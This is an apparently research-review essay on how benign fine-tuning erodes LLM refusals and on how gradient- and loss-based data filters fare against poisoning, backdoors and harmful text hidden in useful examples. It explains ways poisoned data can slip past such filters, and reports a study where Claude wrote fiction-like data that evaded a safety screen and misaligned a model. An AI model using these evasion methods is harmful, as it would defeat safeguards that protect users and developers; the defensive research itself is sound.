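Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to where refusal happens in the network. A model learns about harmful subjects during pre-training, and alignment leaves that knowledge in place. In their account, alignment mainly changes a step near the output that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on ordinary data can disrupt this step without erasing the model's ability to recognise harm.

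Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher information matrix, which they estimate for each block of weights as

$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i g_i^\top,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to harmful request $i$. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, which they call sharpness, indicates how strongly refusals respond to a small change in the most sensitive direction. Averaged over layers, that one direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sharpness for refusals rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the sharpness for science questions rose only 1.2-fold.

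Some of that rise would occur whatever caused the collapse, because the gradient of a refusal grows as the refusal becomes less probable. In a choice between two tokens, a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.01 multiplies the squared gradient norm at the logits by 98. The sharpening may therefore be a result of the lost refusals. But this does not as easily explain why sharpness rose in the final layers while it continued to fall in the middle ones.

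The researchers also used activation patching, which copies a model's internal state at one layer into another model processing the same request. Copying the aligned model's state at the final layer into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its lost preference for refusing. That was almost guaranteed, because little computation remains after the final layer. The smaller effects of copying the states of earlier layers are more informative. When the researchers decoded the fine-tuned model's intermediate states into words, the scores for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

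### Harm that grows with the fourth power of time

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask why training on harmless data should affect refusals at all. If refusals depended on 100 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random change to the weights would have only about one part in 80 million of its squared length in those directions, so it should be harmless.

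Their answer is that training follows a curved path. Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the aligned weights $\theta_0$, and let $t$ be the training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the steps are very small, the weights move at the rate $d\theta/dt=-g(\theta)$. Differentiating again gives their acceleration, $Hg$, where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. To second order, then,

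$$\theta(t)-\theta_0\approx-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg.$$

Suppose $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, so the first term does not affect refusals. Because the loss surface is curved, $Hg$ can still have such a component. The displacement in those directions then starts at zero and grows with the square of time.

The harm grows faster still. Springer and colleagues assume that the aligned model is already as good as possible at giving safe answers. At such an optimum the slope is zero, so small displacements do harm in proportion to their square. If $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull from $Hg$, weighted by how sensitive refusals are to each direction, the harm is about

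$$\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the displacement by 4 and the harm by 16. Tripling it multiplies the harm by 81.

This is a problem for direction filters that score examples only once, using the original weights, as those in *GradShield* and *Follow the Gradient* do. They can remove examples whose gradients point the wrong way at the start, but they don't measure how the weights' path will curve during training. Scoring the examples again during training would detect some of that change.

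Springer and colleagues' formula doesn't support their further claim that better data curation can't fix the problem. The value of $\gamma$ depends on the fine-tuning data, and halving $\gamma$ would cut the harm to a quarter. A filter that selected for a small $\gamma$ could therefore be useful, although $\gamma$ currently takes too much compute to calculate for large models.

The law holds only if refusals depend on few directions, the fine-tuning gradient starts nearly perpendicular to them, and the curvature pulls the weights toward them. The analysis also assumes plain gradient descent with tiny steps and covers only the beginning of training. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker condition can replace the assumption of a perfectly aligned model.

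Their proof also has a gap, because as written it doesn't rule out an error large enough to outweigh the fourth-power term. Its error in approximating the harm can grow with $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ for small $t$. At $t=0.1$, for example, $t^3$ is 0.001 and $t^4$ is 0.0001.

The experiments support parts of the theory but not the growth law. The researchers computed the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominate it. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of that concentration would appear with any 100 answers. They also fine-tuned two models on seven datasets and measured how far the weights moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the more harmful datasets generally moved the weights further in those directions, but a set of Alpaca examples chosen to do damage was an exception.

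They didn't track harm over the course of training, which a test of the fourth-power law would require. The law would explain why refusals sometimes collapse suddenly, but so would the sharp edge of a safety basin.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Filtering worked much better for Bach and colleagues than it did for Guo and colleagues. A likely reason is that the main experiments of Bach and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small addition to each weight matrix $W$:

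$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are long and thin. For a $W$ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 32, the setting in both papers, they contain about 262,000 numbers between them, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Guo and colleagues tried both kinds of fine-tuning on Alpaca, with these attack success rates:

| LLaMA-3.1 version | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
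| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra refusals | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 extra refusals | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

On the released model, switching to LoRA lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after 100 examples by 73 percentage points, far more than choosing different examples did. The model answered fewer harmful requests than it had before fine-tuning. But LoRA protected the model less as the data grew, and after 5,000 examples the ASR was 44.8%. The protection held up better on Qwen2.5, where the released version had an ASR of 9.1%.

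LoRA also preserved the model's knowledge. After training on 5,000 examples, the released LLaMA-3.1 scored 65.3% on MMLU with LoRA and 28.0% with full fine-tuning, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Full fine-tuning had therefore damaged much more than refusals. ASAM, a training method that changes all the weights and favours values around which the loss is flat, helped less than LoRA. After training on 100 examples with ASAM, the released model had an attack success rate of 63.3%.

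Bach and colleagues made one pass over each task with LoRA. Under those gentler conditions, the choice of examples could make a visible difference, but filtering still left the models less safe than before fine-tuning. Their filter also differs from both of Guo and colleagues' rankings. The closer one ranks examples by corrected size, but it adjusts for length and keeps the lowest scores, while Bach and colleagues keep examples near the median of the raw norms. Running Bach and colleagues' filter with Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning settings would show how much of its success depends on LoRA.

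Springer and colleagues give further evidence that selection matters more when training is gentler. They trained for one pass over the data with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, then had a language model grade responses to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (worst). The selected Alpaca examples below are those that He and colleagues' method ranked as most damaging.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full |
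| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 examples of bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| 100 openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

LLaMA-3.2-3B became only slightly more harmful after full fine-tuning on random Alpaca examples, but much more harmful after full fine-tuning on the selected ones. In this case, a separable group of examples caused most of the harm, which is the premise behind filtering. That premise can therefore hold under some training conditions and fail under others.

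LoRA's protection also varied by model. LLaMA-3.2-3B's safety was almost unchanged after LoRA training on all three kinds of ordinary data, but Qwen3-1.7B lost much of its safety with or without LoRA. The extra passes may have hidden some of LoRA's benefit. LoRA gave no protection against openly harmful training answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports an attack success rate of 94% to 96% with standard LoRA when 5% of the training examples were harmful.

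### Restoring refusals with a few examples

If fine-tuning leaves the tendency to refuse in place, a little training should bring refusals back. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without further training, starting each answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000.

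The repair restored the refusals but not the lost knowledge. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the version with 256 extra refusals scored 30.6% on MMLU, and the repair raised this only to 32.7%, less than half the original 66.5%. Most other test scores also changed little, but the version with 10,000 extra refusals lost 10.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one safety example to repair a damaged model. They wrote refusals to 256 harmful requests, used an optimisation method to choose the most useful example, and trained the model on it for ten passes. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for models fine-tuned to summarise conversations.

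| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |

The repair made each model slightly safer than it had been at the start, and summarisation scores fell by at most 0.3 points. Mistral-7B was fairly unsafe to begin with, and one example didn't change that. Zhang and colleagues argue that little data is needed because the safety gradient lies mostly in a few directions, which point nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful examples.

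The timing of the safety data seems to matter more than the amount. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training on 10,000 refusals before fine-tuning didn't prevent a collapse in safety, but training on 10 afterwards could reverse it. Zhang and colleagues compared their repair, which trains on a single safety example after fine-tuning, with Lisa, a method that trains on safety data during fine-tuning. On a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to write database queries, Lisa lowered the ASR from 15.4% to 12.0%, while the single example lowered it to 0%. A repair may not survive the next round of fine-tuning, so a developer should test the model again after each new task.

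These results weaken one of the main arguments for filtering, that it needs no safety data, because writing 10 or 50 refusals takes little work. The repairs also have better reported results than the filter of Bach and colleagues, although no experiment compares the two on the same model and data. The repair experiments measured safety with plain harmful requests, whereas *Follow the Gradient* used attacks designed to get around refusals. A repaired model might do worse against those attacks.

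Adding safety data can teach a model to refuse harmless requests, a problem that removing examples may avoid. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult safety examples alone raised its refusals of ordinary harmless requests from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. For harmless requests worded like attacks, refusals rose from about 21% to between 74% and 84%. A control run hardly changed refusals of ordinary requests and raised refusals of those worded like attacks by 8 to 10 percentage points.

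Guo and colleagues tested their repaired models on knowledge and reading questions, which wouldn't reveal whether the models refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues included a test with open-ended requests, on which the repaired Llama-2 model scored 7.16 out of 10, compared with 7.15 before the repair. The model therefore can't have been refusing ordinary requests very often, but few requests in the test resemble harmful ones.

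A developer can both filter the training data and add safety examples, provided the filter doesn't remove those examples. If Bach and colleagues' filter treated refusals like any other example, it would keep only about two out of ten in a given pass. The developer could exempt the safety examples from the filter or add them in a separate stage after fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* also suggests using its scores in reverse, to give more weight to examples whose gradients support safety, but the paper doesn't test this.

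## Whether the filters stop an adversary

Bach and colleagues tested their filter on public datasets that nobody had written to get past it. A company that sells fine-tuning can't count on such data. A customer may upload a file to strip out the model's refusals, or may unknowingly download a dataset that someone has poisoned by adding examples meant to make the trained model misbehave. A person who knows the filter's rule can choose examples that satisfy it.

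### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Theoretical work on filtering usually assumes the attacker can add examples but not alter existing ones, and often limits the additions to about 3% of the data. That limit is more realistic for a spam filter that learns from many people's email than for a fine-tuning service, where one customer may supply the whole file. Nguyen and colleagues tested files in which 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful.

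Researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the filter. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also assume the attacker has all the clean training data, reasoning that security shouldn't depend on secrecy and that a determined attacker can often work out how a system operates.

Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy, and others want it to stop refusing harmful requests. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally otherwise.

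### Many small gradients

Suppose a filter drops every example whose gradient norm exceeds $C$, and $n$ poisoned examples remain. To first order, training on them once changes the loss of an unsafe response $u$ by

$$\Delta L_u\approx-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_u\cdot g_i\;\ge\;-\eta\,n\,C\,\|g_u\|.$$

The cap limits the size of each example's gradient but not the number of examples. If 100 examples have gradients of norm 1 that all point the same way, their sum has length 100, while a single example of norm 16 contributes only 16. Unrelated gradients add up much more slowly because they point in different directions. For example, the sum of 100 perpendicular gradients of norm 1 has length 10. Coordinated examples can therefore move a model much further than ordinary ones with the same norms.

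The estimate exaggerates the effect of a long run of similar examples, because their gradients shrink as the model learns them. Even so, small gradients can do harm. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for 20 passes on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. Their defence includes an earlier alignment stage that flattens the loss around harmful answers, so that harmful examples start with very small gradients. This stage alone lowered the share of harmful responses from 23.9% to 13.0%. Giving suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning lowered it to 4.4%, and a further change to the alignment stage lowered it to 1.2%. They introduced the weights because they expected small harmful gradients to accumulate over many updates, and the 13.0% that remained after the alignment stage alone is consistent with that.

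A rule that drops only examples with large gradients would do little to protect a model prepared this way, because it would keep the harmful examples.

Filters with relative thresholds can also increase the proportion of harmful examples in the training data. Suppose a file of 1,000 examples contains 50 harmful ones, and a filter keeps the 200 examples nearest the median gradient norm. If the harmful examples have gradient norms similar to the rest, about 10 of them remain, and they still make up 5% of the training data. If 25 remain because their norms are close to the median, their share rises to 12.5%, even though the filter has removed half of them.

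Gradient size can also mislead someone who looks for the harmful examples after training. Influence estimators measure how much each training example contributed to a given prediction, and many use dot products of gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) found in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that these methods overlook groups of examples with low losses. In one test, they trained a classifier on 10,000 clean images plus 150 that included handwritten zeros. The handwritten training images should have mattered most for recognising new zeros, but the estimators consistently failed to rank them highly. Correcting for the size of the loss or gradient improved the rankings by a factor of up to 25 on a standard measure of precision and recall.

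Hammoudeh and Lowd's best method often found every poisoned example without flagging a clean one. But it works backwards from predictions, so a defender needs some idea of which of the model's outputs to examine.

### Filters as limits on the attacker's choices

Steinhardt and colleagues treat a filter as a set $F$ of permitted examples. The attacker can submit anything, but only examples inside $F$ reach the model. The question is then how much damage the worst permitted examples could do. If $D_c$ is the clean data, with $n$ examples, and $D_p$ is the poisoned data, with $\epsilon n$ examples, then

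$$\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\min_\theta\frac1n L(\theta;D_c\cup D_p)\;\le\;\min_\theta\left[\frac1n L(\theta;D_c)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)\right],$$

where $L$ is the total loss on a dataset and $\ell$ the loss on one example. The right-hand side is the average loss on the clean data plus the amount of poison times the highest loss of any permitted example. A stricter filter reduces that highest loss. If it is 2, poison equal to 3% of the clean data adds at most 0.06 to the bound, and poison equal to 30% adds at most 0.6.

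Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to two-class linear classifiers, using filters that removed examples too far from the centre of their class. In some tests the filter used the true centres, which no real defender would know, and in others it used centres estimated from the poisoned data.

| Task | Centres used by the filter | Poison added | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
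| Handwritten 1s and 7s | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

The 4% figures are the worst results among the attacks tried. The theory also gave upper limits of 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs under any attack. The film reviews were much easier to attack, even with an ideal filter. They have 89,527 features, one per word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker can choose from many examples that the filter permits.

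Estimating the centres from poisoned data made the filter far weaker because the poison moved the centres, but the image tasks were still safe with up to 5% poison. Bach and colleagues' filter also takes its thresholds from the data, so a customer who writes most of the training file largely sets them.

These guarantees don't carry over to language models. They require a convex loss, which has no bad local minima for an attacker to exploit, but a neural network's loss isn't convex. They also assume that the filter barely changes the clean data, whereas Bach and colleagues' filter discards most of it.

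In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested a loss filter and four filters that detect unusual examples in other ways. To apply the loss filter, they trained a linear classifier on all the data, discarded the 5% of each class with the highest loss, and trained again. Poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 3% to 24% on a spam task and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

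The loss filter failed because a model that has already trained on poisoned examples may not have a high loss on them. On the spam task, however, the filter kept the error to 10.0% against a version of an earlier attack that was not designed to evade it. It also hampered all of Koh and colleagues' attacks when the defender used a different optimiser or loss function from the one the attacker expected.

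They also found that stronger regularisation sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable, because the classifier became less able to fit the small group of poisoned examples. This happened even though regularisation, which penalises large weights, limits the influence of single examples.

Unlike the loss filter in these tests, a fine-tuning filter can score examples with the original aligned model, which hasn't learned from the poison. An openly harmful answer should then have a high loss, so a magnitude filter has a fair chance of dropping it.

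### Backdoors with low loss

Small-loss selection assumes that bad examples are harder to learn than good ones, but backdoored examples are often easier. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine known attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the images, and tracked the loss during ordinary training. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones, and for six it was almost zero on the poisoned images after two passes through the data.

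A photograph of a horse can resemble one of a deer, so a network needs time to learn the difference. A trigger is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, so a network can learn it as a shortcut. Li and colleagues also found that the more effective the attack, the faster the loss fell.

Co-teaching would probably do badly here, because it discards few images in the early passes. By the time it discards many, images with a simple trigger would have some of the lowest losses, so it would keep them. A filter that scores examples with an unpoisoned model and rejects the poison from the first batch could do better, because the model would never learn the shortcut and the loss on poisoned examples would stay high. This would work only if very few poisoned examples got through early on.

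Three of the nine attacks don't fit this pattern. Two, which work on the network's internal features, slowed the fall in loss, and the third didn't bring it close to zero within two passes. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found in small models that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean, contrasting data. A defender who examines the poisoned part separately could therefore underestimate its effect.

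Dropping the examples with the lowest loss isn't a solution either. Some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average for poisoned images is low, and two of the attacks still worked with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. Later in training, many clean images also have a low loss. Li and colleagues instead widened the gap between clean and poisoned images by pushing an example's loss back up whenever it fell below 0.5. Poisoned images fell below this level anyway because the network learned them so quickly. The method then set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trained the network to unlearn them. Across ten attacks, this reduced the backdoor's success to about the level of random guessing, with almost no drop in accuracy on clean images.

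Very few poisoned examples may be enough to install a backdoor in a language model too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning. The backdoor in their main experiments only made the model produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. But if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, the percentage a filter removes can be misleading, since removing 95% of 5,000 poisoned documents still leaves 250.

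### Filtering by the shape of the gradient

The best results for filtering out backdoors come from a method that ignores the gradient's size. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, compute each example's gradient for the last layer of the model, which converts its internal state into scores for the next token. This gradient is a matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into separate directions and gives the strength $\sigma_j$ of each. GradSentry takes the 16 strongest and measures how evenly the strength is spread:

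$$p_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l\sigma_l},\qquad \bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j.$$

The score is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 are equal. Multiplying the gradient by ten changes every $\sigma_j$ but none of the $p_j$, so making a poisoned example's gradient smaller doesn't help it pass the filter. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and output from them. The filter looks for a gap between low and high scores and drops every example above the gap. If it finds no clear gap, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

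Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Without a defence, the backdoor worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and the backdoor's success rate fell to zero. It also found all of them when anywhere from 1% to 90% of the examples were poisoned.

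GradSentry also discarded some clean examples. On files with no poison, it kept more than 99% of the examples from three datasets but only 89.4% of those from WebQA, a set of web search questions. When WebQA contained poison, 42% to 46% of the examples it removed were clean, judging from its reported accuracy scores. Zhao and colleagues don't say what these examples had in common.

Answer length may explain part of the result. The gradient of the last layer is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. If only the answer counts toward the loss, as is usual in fine-tuning, an answer of $T$ tokens can score at most $\log T/\log 16$. A six-token answer can score at most 0.65, too low to be flagged at the fallback threshold of 0.7, whatever it contains. Answers to trivia questions are usually short, and every poisoned answer in these tests had the same long phrase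 added, which invited the user to click on a link. GradSentry may have been detecting the extra length as well as the backdoor. A test on data with long clean answers would help separate the two.

Zhao and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows the scoring method and tries to make the poisoned examples look more ordinary while keeping the same trigger and malicious output. GradSentry again found every poisoned example, on all four datasets and at both strengths of the attack, which is stronger evidence than most defences have. Zhao and colleagues limit their claim to the attack they tested, because a stronger attacker could try to minimise the score directly. The result is also little evidence about data that weakens refusals in general, which needs neither a trigger nor a fixed output.

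### Harmful text inside useful examples

A filter that keeps or drops whole examples has trouble when one example contains both useful and harmful text. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that contain a harmful exchange among ordinary material, such as mathematics problems. Two models built to flag unsafe text blocked far fewer of these examples than of the same harmful exchanges on their own. A filter that averages loss over each example would probably have a similar problem, because the harmless tokens around the harmful ones lower the example's average loss.

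The defence that An and colleagues propose works on single tokens. It uses two reference models, the aligned model and a copy that they deliberately made unsafe. With the settings they chose, the weight on a token's gradient is approximately

$$w_t\approx\min\left(1,\ \frac{2\,p_{\text{aligned}}}{p_{\text{aligned}}+p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right),$$

where the two probabilities are those that the reference models give to the token. If the aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the unsafe one gives it 0.5, the weight is 0.04. As with TOSS, a token that both models find equally improbable keeps its full weight.

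The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning with and without the defence. Each column heading gives the useful task and the source of the harmful test requests.

| Model | Mathematics, HEx-PHI | Mathematics, BeaverTails | Summaries, HEx-PHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2% → 1.3% | 37.7% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2% → 33.3% | 54.5% → 26.5% | 83.3% → 40.9% |
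| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5% → 42.0% | 59.7% → 19.0% | 90.0% → 75.4% |

The defence had the lowest attack success rate of the four methods in every column, and scores on the useful tasks changed by between −4.1 and +1.1 points. But it came close to stopping the attack in only two of the nine cases, and in the other seven the model still answered between 19.0% and 75.4% of the harmful requests. An and colleagues note that the method depends on the unsafe reference model. If that model's training didn't cover a kind of harm, the two models may give similar probabilities to the harmful tokens, which then keep their weight.

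They also tested a backdoor version, in which the useful task acted as the trigger. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered fewer than 2% of harmful requests without the trigger and between 71% and 91% with it. The defence reduced the rate with the trigger to between 20% and 49%. A provider who tested such a model only with harmful requests that lacked the trigger would conclude it was safe. This is a particular problem for GradShield, which leaves a file unfiltered if the fine-tuned model passes its safety test.

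Some damaging data contains little that a screen would flag as harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues had Claude write training data to get past a safety screen. After enough attempts, Claude produced data, mostly fiction and role-play, that passed the screen and still made a small research model misaligned.

### The missing test of magnitude filters

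No published experiment appears to have tested whether a magnitude filter protects alignment against an adversary who knows the filter's rule. Bach et al. used only ordinary datasets. Nguyen et al., Zhao et al., and An et al. studied poisoned data, but none included a loss or gradient-norm filter in their comparisons. Koh et al. came closest with their tests of a loss filter, but they used linear classifiers.

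A useful test would compare the filter with random selection of the same number of examples. It would also report how many poisoned examples remain after filtering and measure refusals with and without any trigger. Openly harmful answers would probably be the easiest to filter, because an aligned model assigns them low probability. Harmful text mixed with useful material, and large groups of examples with ordinary gradient norms, would be harder.
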